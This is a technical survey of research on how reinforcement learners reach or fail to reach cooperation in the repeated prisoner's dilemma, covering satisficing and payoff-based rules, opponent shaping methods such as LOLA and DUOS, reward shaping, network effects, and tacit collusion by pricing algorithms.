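Karandikar and colleagues avoided this problem by occasionally shifting a player's aspiration at random. A slight rise makes mutual defection unsatisfactory, so the player starts searching again. A rise can also interrupt cooperation, but aspirations then tend to fall back into the range where only cooperation satisfies both players. Karandikar and colleagues proved that, when these shifts are very rare and aspirations adjust slowly enough, the pair spends almost all its time cooperating, wherever it started.

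Crandall tested the version without shifts in 50 games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.01. The starting aspirations were random, but high enough that no outcome could give both players more than they aspired to. All 50 pairs learned to cooperate. In the same game, memoryless Q-learners learned to defect every time. So did pairs using WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its action probabilities directly and learns faster when it is losing.

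The rule was almost as reliable in the stag hunt, where 49 of the 50 pairs cooperated. It did badly in Shapley's game, a three-action game in which the players do best by taking turns to win. The satisficing learners kept playing at random and averaged 1/3 a round, while Q-learners came close to 1/2. Satisficing learners judge each round separately, so they can't take into account the benefit of taking turns. They would settle for 3 in the dilemma where McAvoy and colleagues' populations learned to alternate and averaged 4. Crandall also notes that the rule isn't suited to payoffs that vary at random.

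### A rule that finds the highest total

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, wanted a rule that each turbine in a wind farm could follow using only its own output and that would still maximise the output of the whole farm. The turbines affect one another's output in ways that engineers understand poorly, and no turbine can observe what the others are doing.

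Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and it has one of two moods, content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with a very small probability εᶜ it tries another. As long as its action and payoff match the benchmarks, nothing changes. If either differs, the agent has to decide whether to accept the new pair. It does so with probability

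ε^(1 − u),

where u is the new payoff. If it accepts, the new action and payoff become its benchmarks and it is content. Otherwise it is discontent, and in the next round it picks an action at random and faces the same decision about whatever that action earns. With ε = 0.001, an agent accepts a payoff of 2/3 one time in ten and a payoff of 0 one time in a thousand.

The rule works because these probabilities multiply. In Marden and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, T = 2/3, R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0. If two discontented players happen to cooperate together, the chance that both accept the result is ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/2) = ε. In general it is

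ε^(2 − total payoff).

The two players' payoffs total 1 for mutual cooperation and 2/3 for every other outcome, so the pair has a chance of only ε^(4/3) of settling on any one of the others. Once both players are content, one experiment by either is usually enough to make both discontent, and experiments are equally rare whatever the pair has settled on. All four outcomes therefore last equally long, but the pair enters mutual cooperation more often, and increasingly so as ε shrinks.

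Marden and colleagues prove this for any number of players. As ε approaches 0, the players spend nearly all their time content with an outcome that has the highest possible total payoff, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. The constant c has to exceed the number of players. The game also has to be interdependent, meaning that whatever everyone is doing, any group of players can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because a player's payoff always changes when its partner switches actions.

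A small example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the first player earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, regardless of what the second player does. The second player earns 3/4 if both choose B, 1/4 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Their total payoff is highest, at 1, when both choose B. But the second player's discontent can't affect the first player's payoff, so the first player can stay content with A. Marden and colleagues show that both may still be playing A in the long run.

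If T + S is greater than 2R, one player exploiting the other gives a higher total than mutual cooperation, and the theorem then predicts exploitation. The prediction also depends on the units in which each player measures its payoffs. If one player in the game above divided all its payoffs by four before applying the rule, the total would be 0.625 for mutual cooperation and 0.667 for the outcome in which its partner exploits it. A player who understood the rule would therefore avoid understating its payoffs and might be tempted to exaggerate them.

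### How long the search takes

The theorem describes the limit as ε approaches 0, and learning slows as ε shrinks. The table gives approximate figures for the prisoner's dilemma above, calculated from the rule with c = 2. Marden and colleagues use this value in their example, although the theorem strictly requires a slightly larger one.

| ε | Rounds before both players are content | Rounds they then stay content | Chance that they have settled on cooperation |
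|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 5,000 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 500,000 | 75% |
| 0.000001 | 1.3 million | 500 billion | 97% |

At one round a second, 500 billion rounds would take about 16,000 years. A pair that settled on mutual defection would typically stay there for that long too, so the 97% is close to a one-off chance of success. Making recovery from bad outcomes quicker also makes bad outcomes more common. The satisficing rule is far quicker in this game because its players reject mutual defection while their aspirations are above P, whereas Marden and colleagues' players always have some chance of accepting it.

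A little communication may help, though agents that use it no longer depend on their own payoffs alone. *Achieving Pareto Optimality In Games Via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) presents an algorithm in which each agent sends a one-bit signal of whether it is satisfied. The expected payoff lost by not playing the best outcome from the start grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Would a rival use such a rule?

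A wind farm's owner chooses the rule for every turbine and wants the highest total output, so it doesn't matter whether one turbine could produce more under a different rule. Each of two rival firms, however, has to consider whether it could earn more by switching rules. Both rules were chosen because they lead to good outcomes when everyone uses them, but a firm that cares only about its own profit will also want to know how they do against other algorithms.

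A satisficing learner eventually protects itself from a partner who always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it can get only 1 or 0 against this partner. Neither satisfies it at first, so it cooperates about half the time and averages 0.5. At α = 0.01, its aspiration falls from 3 to 1 in about 160 rounds. The next time it defects, the payoff of 1 satisfies it, so it keeps defecting. Marden and colleagues' rule can take much longer to settle. In their game with ε = 0.000001, a player facing a constant defector would play at random for about 20,000 rounds before accepting a payoff.

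An ordinary Q-learner is a harder opponent for a satisficing learner because it keeps experimenting. If a memoryless Q-learner has learned to defect but still cooperates in 5% of rounds, always defecting against it would earn an average of 1.2 a round. But the occasional payoff of 5 raises the satisficing learner's aspiration above 1, so mutual defection no longer satisfies it and it tries cooperating again. Its aspiration hovers around 1 and is a running average of its payoffs, so it earns about 1 a round, while the Q-learner earns about 1.7.

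A satisficing learner can also fail to take advantage of a generous partner. If its aspiration is 2 and it happens to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, it will earn 3 forever instead of switching to defection, which would earn it 5.

Crandall and colleagues compared satisficing with other approaches in a tournament of 11 algorithms, none of which could see its partner's actions or payoffs. Each pair played 50 matches of 300,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of the satisficing rule came first and third. R-lopars, the algorithm that uses its own last action and reward as its state, came second. Its Q-values start at the level they would have if it earned the best payoff in every round. On the scale of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all three averaged about 1.8 per round.

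Crandall and colleagues then let the more successful algorithms spread through a population, and R-lopars took over completely in the prisoner's dilemma. This didn't follow from the averages, because the partners each algorithm is likely to meet change as other algorithms die out. Across all 12 games in the study, satisficing learners did very well with copies of themselves but less well than R-lopars when paired with other algorithms. All 11 algorithms started with equal shares of the population, so we can't tell from this result whether R-lopars could have invaded a population of only satisficing learners.

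### The choice of algorithm as a game

That question concerns learning equilibrium, a term Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003. Clifton and Riché developed the idea in 2020 in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the base game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, from the learning game, in which each party's only move is to submit a learning algorithm. A party's payoff in the learning game is its algorithm's long-run average reward. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different one while the other party keeps its own.

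Doing well in self-play isn't enough to meet this standard. Reaching a Nash equilibrium of the base game isn't enough either, because a party might still gain by submitting an algorithm that steers its partner away from that equilibrium. Learning equilibria can also be bad for everyone, since two programs that always defect form one.

Two satisficing learners come surprisingly close to a cooperative learning equilibrium in some prisoner's dilemmas. A dissatisfied learner cooperates half the time, so a partner who defects against it earns an average of

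(T + P) / 2

until its aspiration falls to P, and about P after that. If T + P is at most 2R, this is no better than steady cooperation. A cleverer program could coax the learner back into cooperating and then betray it again, but when T + P is at most 2R, the rounds spent coaxing cost at least as much as the betrayal gains. So no program, however well informed, can average more than R against a satisficing learner whose aspiration starts above S. Two slow learners with suitably high starting aspirations almost always earn R together, and a party that switched to another algorithm could gain only by avoiding the small chance that they fail.

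With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T + P is exactly 2R, so the argument only just holds. If T were 6, defecting against a dissatisfied learner would earn 3.5 a round. A program could then average more than 3 by alternating long spells of defection with long spells of cooperation that restore the learner's aspiration. Pavlov also can't be a best reply to itself when T + P is greater than 2R.

The argument also depends on counting only long-run averages. For a party with γ = 0.9, betraying a satisficing learner that adjusts at α = 0.01 yields 5 now and about 3 a round until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. The total is about 32, compared with 30 for cooperating. A higher α would bring on mutual defection sooner, making betrayal less attractive, but it would also make two satisficing learners more likely to fail to reach cooperation.

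Clifton and Riché build the threat of punishment into the learning algorithm. The parties agree in advance on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of their rewards, and can do so before they know what environment their learners will face. Each learner divides its time into blocks. In a block, it normally learns the policy that maximises the agreed measure and then plays it. If the other player departed from the scheme during the previous block, it instead learns and plays a policy that holds the other player's reward down. The punishment lasts for a limited time, so cooperation can resume. Clifton and Riché prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium under technical conditions, provided each player can verify whether the other's actions match the agreed algorithm.

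When the players can't verify this directly, each can test whether the other's recent actions look more like those of a cooperative learner or another kind of learner. Clifton and Riché tried such a test in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with slightly noisy rewards. Learners that used it cooperated with copies of themselves but ended up in mutual defection against an ordinary learner. The method requires each player to see the other's actions and rewards, so a learner that sees only its own payoffs can't use it.

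## What do extra information or changed rewards add?

Clifton and Riché's learners can sustain cooperation because each one sees the other's actions and rewards. Learners that would otherwise defect can also come to cooperate if they know how their partner learns, see its actions, receive a different reward or choose whom to play. But a firm can usually change only its own algorithm, so it also matters what happens when only one of the two players has this help.

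### Knowing how the partner learns

A learner that follows its own payoff gradient treats its partner as fixed and usually ends up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping by dropping that assumption. In its method, LOLA, the learner's update accounts for how its current strategy will affect one gradient step by its partner.

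Let x be the learner's strategy, y its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. If the partner's learning rate is η, its next step is

Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y.

After that step, the learner's return will be approximately

V₁ + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y.

The learner differentiates this with respect to its own strategy. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂V₁/∂y as a constant at this point, which gives

∂V₁/∂x + η (∂V₁/∂y)(∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

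The first term is the ordinary gradient. The extra term is how much a change in the partner's strategy would help the learner, multiplied by how much the learner can alter the direction in which the partner moves.

In a single round of the donation game, the extra term is zero, because the partner's gradient is −c whatever the learner does. In the repeated game, the learner can change that gradient by reciprocating. Suppose it cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, while the partner simply cooperates in a share y of rounds. The partner's gradient is then b(p − q) − c. Working through the formula, the learner's gradients are

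for p: −cy + ηb[b − c(p − q)],

for q: −c(1 − y) − ηb[b − c(p − q)].

With b = 1, c = 0.5, y = 0.5 and p − q = 0.2, the ordinary gradient is −0.25 for both p and q, so an ordinary learner becomes less cooperative in every situation. The extra term adds 0.9η to the gradient for p and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for q. If η is above about 0.28, the learner raises p and lowers q, moving towards tit-for-tat. Once p − q exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 here, the partner's gradient points towards more cooperation.

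Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on memory-one learners with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and γ = 0.96. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 of permanent defection, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. When the learners estimated their gradients from sampled games, ordinary learners again averaged −1.98 and LOLA learners averaged −1.17. The LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in AI, this surprised the researchers, who had not built the strategy in.

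The next table gives the average payoff to a learner using the rule on the left.

| | Against an ordinary gradient learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary gradient learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

If two parties had to choose between these rules, each would do better with LOLA whatever the other chose. Even the ordinary learner does better against LOLA than against another ordinary learner. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version, which assumes that the partner uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA itself did, so the added complexity didn't help. They left open whether an opponent that searched more widely for a weakness could exploit LOLA.

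To get these results, a learner needs to know its partner's strategy, payoffs and learning rate, and it has to be right about how the partner learns. It can estimate the strategy from observed actions, but it then cooperates less. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour when they knew each other's strategies, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them.

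LOLA's assumption about the partner is also false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) explains that each player then tries to influence the other's learning while assuming that the other isn't doing the same. As a result, LOLA learners can move away from a point that is stable for ordinary learners. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents a later variant, POLA, which still needs the partner's payoffs and an assumption about how the partner learns.

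### Shaping a partner over many games

LOLA looks only one update ahead. The learner in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* plays a series of games against a partner that updates between games, and it maximises its total reward over the series. It treats the partner's learning as part of the environment. Its long memory lets it pick up signs of how the partner is changing without seeing the partner's strategy or knowing its learning rule.

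The main technical difficulty is that a partner usually learns from a batch of parallel games. Suppose there are 100 games, and defecting once earns the learner an extra 2 in one of them. The partner then becomes slightly less cooperative, which lowers the learner's later reward by 0.03 in every game. Averaged over all 100 games, the gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03, so defecting was a mistake. A learner that considered only the one game would compare a gain of 2 with a loss of 0.03. The learning-aware method makes the two effects comparable by dividing the current game's reward by the number of parallel games and adding the average later reward from all of them.

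Two related methods also train a shaper in advance on many series of games. Before each game, M-FOS sees its partner's current strategy and then chooses an entire new strategy of its own. SHAPER relies on its memory of past play, and its designers train it by varying it at random and keeping the variations that score well.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a rule, DUOS, for updating a strategy. After each match, the rule adjusts the learner's probability of cooperating in each state, using the learner's payoff table, its own play and rewards, and how often its partner cooperated in each state. In the first stage of training, 40% of the partners were copies, 40% were ordinary gradient learners, and the rest always cooperated or always defected. Lee and colleagues later added opponents they had trained to exploit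 the rule.

After training, the rule stays fixed, and the learner starts from a random strategy with each new partner. During play it needs only its own payoffs and its partner's actions, and in the prisoner's dilemma a player can infer those actions from its own payoffs. The extra information comes from the training, which covers hundreds of thousands of series of games with partners whose behaviour the researchers control.

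Lee and colleagues compared nine methods with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could update between matches. The table shows how six of the shaping methods did against an ordinary gradient learner, which could see its partner's exact strategy.

| Method | What it uses about its partner during play | Its payoff per round | The ordinary learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
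| DUOS | Actions | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | Current strategy | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | Actions, payoffs, an assumed learning rule | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | Actions | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA | Actions, payoffs, an assumed learning rule | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Learning-aware policy gradient (reconstruction) | Actions | 2.02 | 1.93 |

Shaping clearly still produces a gain with an ordinary partner, but for the first four methods most of that gain comes from exploiting the partner. By the last match, DUOS's partner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. The partner's payoff averaged 0.90 over the series, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Only LOLA brought both players close to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

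DUOS achieves this by changing its strategy as its partner learns. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned about 1.4 in the last match instead of 4.4.

When DUOS played a copy of itself, by contrast, both players cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds and averaged 2.93 over the series. M-FOS pairs barely cooperated unless they had trained against each other, after which they averaged 2.99. Pairs of different shapers often did badly. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35, and DUOS and POLA earned 1.28 and 1.48, though DUOS and LOLA earned 2.58 and 2.76. So a method that can steer a learner that doesn't steer back may gain little against another shaper.

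DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.18, but its designers, Lee and colleagues, also ran the tournament, and some of the comparisons are weak. No code had been released for the learning-aware policy gradient, so they built their own version. It reproduced the original's results against ordinary learners but not those with a mixed pool of partners, so its low score is poor evidence about the original. They left out two other shaping methods because they couldn't reliably reproduce the published results. One method succeeded in one of three runs with its published settings, and the other failed in all six of its runs.

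DUOS's success also didn't extend to the Coin Game, where its designers used a simpler rule that could shrink or reverse an ordinary learning step but not enlarge it. After training, the rule left the step almost unchanged, so DUOS learned much as an ordinary learner would. Other researchers have set up a similar contest between language models, with one shaper and one ordinary learner (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025).

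### Seeing only the partner's actions

Morri and colleagues tried to induce cooperation without modelling how the partner learns. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, uses a Q-function Q(s, a, o), which estimates the learner's return when it takes action a and the other player takes action o in state s. The learner also trains a model, f(a), that predicts its partner's reply to each action it might take. It combines the two in a cooperative Q-function,

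Q_C(s, a, o) = Q(s, a, o) + λ Q(s, f(a), a),

and a defecting one,

Q_D(s, a, o) = Q(s, a, o) − μ Q(s, f(a), a).

In the second term of each version, the learner swaps the players' places. It treats the action it expects from its partner as its own and looks up the value of that position. The cooperative version adds this value, and the defecting version subtracts it. The weights λ and μ set how much the partner's position counts.

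Morri and colleagues' experiments use the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round with λ = 1, a learner that expects its partner to defect scores 0 + 4 = 4 by cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 by defecting. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it scores 3 + 3 = 6 by cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 by defecting. It therefore cooperates in both cases. With these payoffs, it does so whenever λ is above 1/3, the game's ratio of cost to benefit, c/b.

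A learner that cooperates regardless is easy to exploit. Against PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts action probabilities, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 a round and PPO earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a test for switching between the two policies. The learner keeps a running total of disappointments, G, and updates it after each round:

G ← max{0, G + expected value − actual value}.

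The actual value is Q_C for the partner's action. The expected value is the average of Q_C over the actions that the learner's cooperative policy would take in the partner's place. When G exceeds a threshold, the learner follows its defecting policy for K rounds, resets G to 0, and returns to cooperating.

Suppose the learner's cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time, and only the current round's payoffs count. When the learner cooperates, it expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from a similar partner. G rises by 2.85 if the partner defects and falls by 0.15 if the partner cooperates, though never below 0. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger punishment. A partner that defected once every 20 rounds would never trigger it, so the test allows about as much defection as the learner's own policy produces.

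The length of the punishment also matters. If every defection brought K rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumed, a partner would have no reason to defect when

γ + γ² + … + γᴷ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

With K = 1, this is the condition for Pavlov to be stable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no γ below 1 meets it, but two rounds of punishment are enough when γ is at least 0.62. A learner that can choose K can therefore sustain cooperation in a game where Pavlov can't.

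In the experiments, the switching learner and PPO together earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The result was the same whether Morri and colleagues trained both policies beforehand or had the switching learner train them while it played PPO. The partner therefore doesn't need to use the method for the gain to occur, but it does need to be able to learn. Against a partner that always defects, the switching learner would return to cooperating after every punishment and earn S until the test triggered again. With K = 8 and two rounds at S each time, it would average 0.8 a round, compared with 1 for always defecting.

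Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, and either player can temporarily disable the other by zapping it. Two PPO learners earned about 14 in total, compared with about 18 for PPO and the purely cooperative learner and about 16 for PPO and the switching learner. The results varied too much over five runs to establish a ranking, but the switching learner tried to zap far more often than learners in cooperative self-play. Punishment makes sense when a partner is taking advantage, but part of the problem in this game was dividing up the work.

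Morri and colleagues say that their learners use only their own rewards, and the learners never observe the partner's. But each learner sees its partner's actions and assumes that the partner's position is worth about what the same position would be worth to itself. This requires both players to have the same actions and the same order of payoffs, though the payoffs don't have to be equal. The method also reached full cooperation when one player had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other had 9, 7, −2 and −4. If the partner preferred mutual defection, however, the learner would misjudge what helped or hurt the partner.

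The claim that the learner has no access to its partner's policy also has a gap, because the formula for updating the learner's own policy averages over the partner's action probabilities. An estimate could replace those probabilities, as it does in the switching test, but the formula doesn't use one.

The switching idea comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's deep version of tit-for-tat, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They trained cooperative and selfish policies for both players, then built an agent that switches between the two kinds of policy according to its partner's behaviour. Like the switching test, this gives a learning partner a reason to cooperate even if the partner doesn't use the method. But the training requires shared rewards and control of both players, which two rival firms wouldn't normally have. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation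 replaces these requirements with the assumption that the two players are alike. Designers build reciprocity into both methods, whereas LOLA learners develop it through their updates.

### Changing the rewards

A designer can also leave the algorithm alone and give the learner a different reward, much as a critic can by praising whatever is good for the pair. With inequity aversion, the learner subtracts a penalty from its payoff whenever the two players earn different amounts:

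reward = own payoff − e × (amount behind) − g × (amount ahead).

Here e measures envy and g measures guilt. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5g, so cooperating is better if g is above 0.4, or in general above (T − R)/(T − S). Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5e and defecting is still worth 1. When g is above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the other does.

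Inequity aversion doesn't help much if only one player has it. In a single round, the unmodified partner still earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, and the inequity-averse player's best reply is to defect too. That player avoids lasting exploitation, but both players end up defecting, as they would have without the change. An inequity-averse learner also has to know what its partner earns.

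Fairness terms can favour defection when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose e = 0.8 and g = 0.3. If both players have payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player prefers cooperating with a cooperator, which is worth 3, to defecting, which is worth 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8. If the other player instead has the payoffs of 9, 7, −2 and −4 from Morri and colleagues' uneven game, mutual cooperation leaves the first player 4 behind and is worth 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2 to it. Defecting against a cooperator puts it 8 ahead and is worth 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.6, so it now prefers to defect. As Morri and colleagues describe, Demir and colleagues (2026) have adapted fairness terms to allow for such differences.

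Other researchers let learning determine the new reward. Wang and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary process to select motivations that led agents to behave altruistically. Eccles and colleagues (2019) adjusted a learner's reward according to how sociable its partner seemed.

A learner might also pay its partner to cooperate. If Alice and Bob always defect, each earns 1. If Alice keeps defecting but offers Bob 1.5 whenever he cooperates, he earns 1.5 by cooperating, and she earns 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Both gain even if Bob uses an ordinary learning algorithm, but Alice gets most of the gain and still doesn't cooperate. If each offers the other 2.5 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the better action for both, and the payments cancel out when they both cooperate. This only works if the players have some way to make payments and each learner counts what it receives as reward.

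Lee and colleagues' tournament included one method with an altered reward, Reciprocator, which ties part of its reward to its partner's returns. Against an ordinary gradient learner, it earned 1.08 a round while its partner earned 1.93. It did much better with other cooperative methods, such as LOLA, with which it earned 2.47 to LOLA's 2.72. When each method played a copy of itself, Reciprocator scored 0.62, LOLA 0.43 and ordinary gradient learners 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the lowest score and 1 is DUOS's score. In this test, the altered reward helped Reciprocator cooperate with copies of itself but not with an ordinary learner.

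Even these results took a lot of extra information and practice. Reciprocator saw its partner's strategy and payoffs and played 2,048 unscored practice matches against that strategy for every update. Over 50 scored matches, this came to about 2 million practice rounds, compared with 1,000 scored rounds. The results also depended on details of the code. Lee and colleagues reproduced the method's effect in all eight runs with the released program but in none of the eight with the published formula.

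### Choosing partners and neighbours

In larger populations, a designer can change who meets whom without altering anyone's rewards. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 learners on networks and had each play the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. The payoffs were T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3, so the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. Each learner used a neural network to estimate its Q-values and saw only its current opponent's last action.

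Agents cooperated more in sparse networks. In random networks, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded about 20%. Son and colleagues also measured path length, the average number of links separating two agents. In random networks with a path length below 2.5, mutual defection made up more than 80% of interactions in all but one case. In networks where a few agents had many links, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of interactions when the path length was above 3.

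Son and colleagues suggest that agents with many neighbours less often face the same strategy twice in a row, which has an effect like lowering γ. They also suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. To separate these effects, they varied path length while keeping the average number of neighbours at four, and again found more defection when paths were short. But the rewiring that shortens paths also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

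Their account of why cooperation appears at all is less convincing. They calculate that, against an opponent who retaliates, always cooperating is worth 20 and always defecting is worth −19.5 at γ = 0.99. Those values are right for a player who can connect its defection to the retaliation. But these learners' states record only the opponent's last action, not their own, so a Q-learning update does not directly count the retaliation against the defection that caused it. Some of the cooperation may therefore depend on out-of-date estimates, as it does among learners without memory.

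In a second set of experiments, each agent chose one partner per round from the whole population, based on the candidates' recent actions. Mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw only the last action, but peaked only at around 100,000 when they saw the last five or ten. With a longer record, a defector can tell agents who always cooperate from those who retaliate, and can keep choosing the ones who always cooperate until they learn to retaliate too.

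Agents cooperated less when they were told exactly whom they were playing. When they could see only one past action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of interactions and then fell to about 20%. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Many agents choose to play with a cooperator, which has to learn separately to retaliate against each identified agent that exploits it, while a defector is rarely chosen and has to learn only how to treat the one partner it picks. Cooperation rose back above 50% when agents could see more past actions, probably because they then relied less on identity and more on behaviour.

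All 32 agents ran the same algorithm, so these experiments don't show whether cooperation would survive an agent running a different one. An outsider that always defects earns 0.3 from an unconditional cooperator and −0.2 from an agent that retaliates on seeing its record. If a share f of its partners retaliate and the rest cooperate, it averages 0.3 − 0.5f, compared with 0.2 for cooperating. By this rough calculation, defection earns more unless at least a fifth of the outsider's partners retaliate. If longer records let the outsider pick out the unconditional cooperators, retaliation by a fifth of the population would no longer be enough to deter defection.

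## Do the findings hold for pricing algorithms and language models?

Two sellers of similar goods are often in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation between sellers harms buyers, and economists call it tacit collusion when the sellers reach it without an agreement. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover pricing software that learned to collude by itself.

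### Q-learners that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each firm chooses one of 15 prices in every round and remembers all the firms' prices from the previous round. With two firms, each learner has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values, compared with four states and eight Q-values in the two-action prisoner's dilemma.

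We can turn this market into a prisoner's dilemma by allowing only two prices. One is 1.473, the equilibrium price of a single round, and the other is 1.925, which maximises the firms' joint profit. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The demand formula then gives one firm these profits per round:

| | The other charges 1.925 | The other charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | R = 0.337 | S = 0.118 |
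| **Charge 1.473** | T = 0.368 | P = 0.223 |

With these payoffs, Pavlov is stable at any γ above about 0.27. Cooperation is a little harder to sustain in the full game, because a firm can earn more than 0.368 by undercutting less drastically, at a price of about 1.65. This raises the threshold for grim trigger from 0.21 to about 0.4, still far below the 0.95 that the learners used.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain,

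(average profit − P) / (R − P),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average gain was always between 70% and 90%. For the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some later groups of three or four did about as well as the algorithms.

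Most of this gain depended on patience and memory. When γ fell to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%, and as much as 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the equilibrium price lies between two of the 15 available prices. Learners without memory also gained little. Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless learners did cooperate, but they kept exploring at a constant rate, while the pricing algorithms gradually stopped exploring.

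High prices alone don't show that the firms had learned to punish undercutting. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, and then let both firms follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. The forced cut lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

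After a small forced price cut, both firms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues regard this as a sign of punishment, since there would be no obvious reason for prices to fall further first if they were only drifting back to their resting point. They never observed grim trigger, which exploring learners could not have sustained for long.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

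The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for departing from them. Economists call high prices supported this way genuine collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls high prices "spurious" collusion when they arise even though collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes spurious collusion as the algorithms' failure to find a profitable price cut.

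By this standard, the cooperation between memoryless learners is spurious, because it depends on out-of-date estimates. The price-cut test seemed to show that cooperation between learners with memory is not spurious. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenge that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, repeated the test and got much the same result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier pattern.

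They then forced one firm to raise its price. This gives the rival extra customers, so there is nothing to punish. In 960 pairs, the rival still cut its price, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises set off the same price wars. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that this happens even when the algorithms have learned prices below the competitive level. Learners that use neural networks may behave differently. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), deep Q-networks lowered their prices after a rival's cut but generally accommodated a rise.

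A response that ignores who defected can still deter undercutting. Pavlov defects whenever the players' last actions differed, yet it can be an equilibrium. Another of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's findings calls for the same caution. In each of 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. But two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every state, within two rounds.

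The stronger evidence against deterrence is that firms could profit from undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each firm's fixed strategy. Cutting the price for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the best response raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could have gained by changing its strategy.

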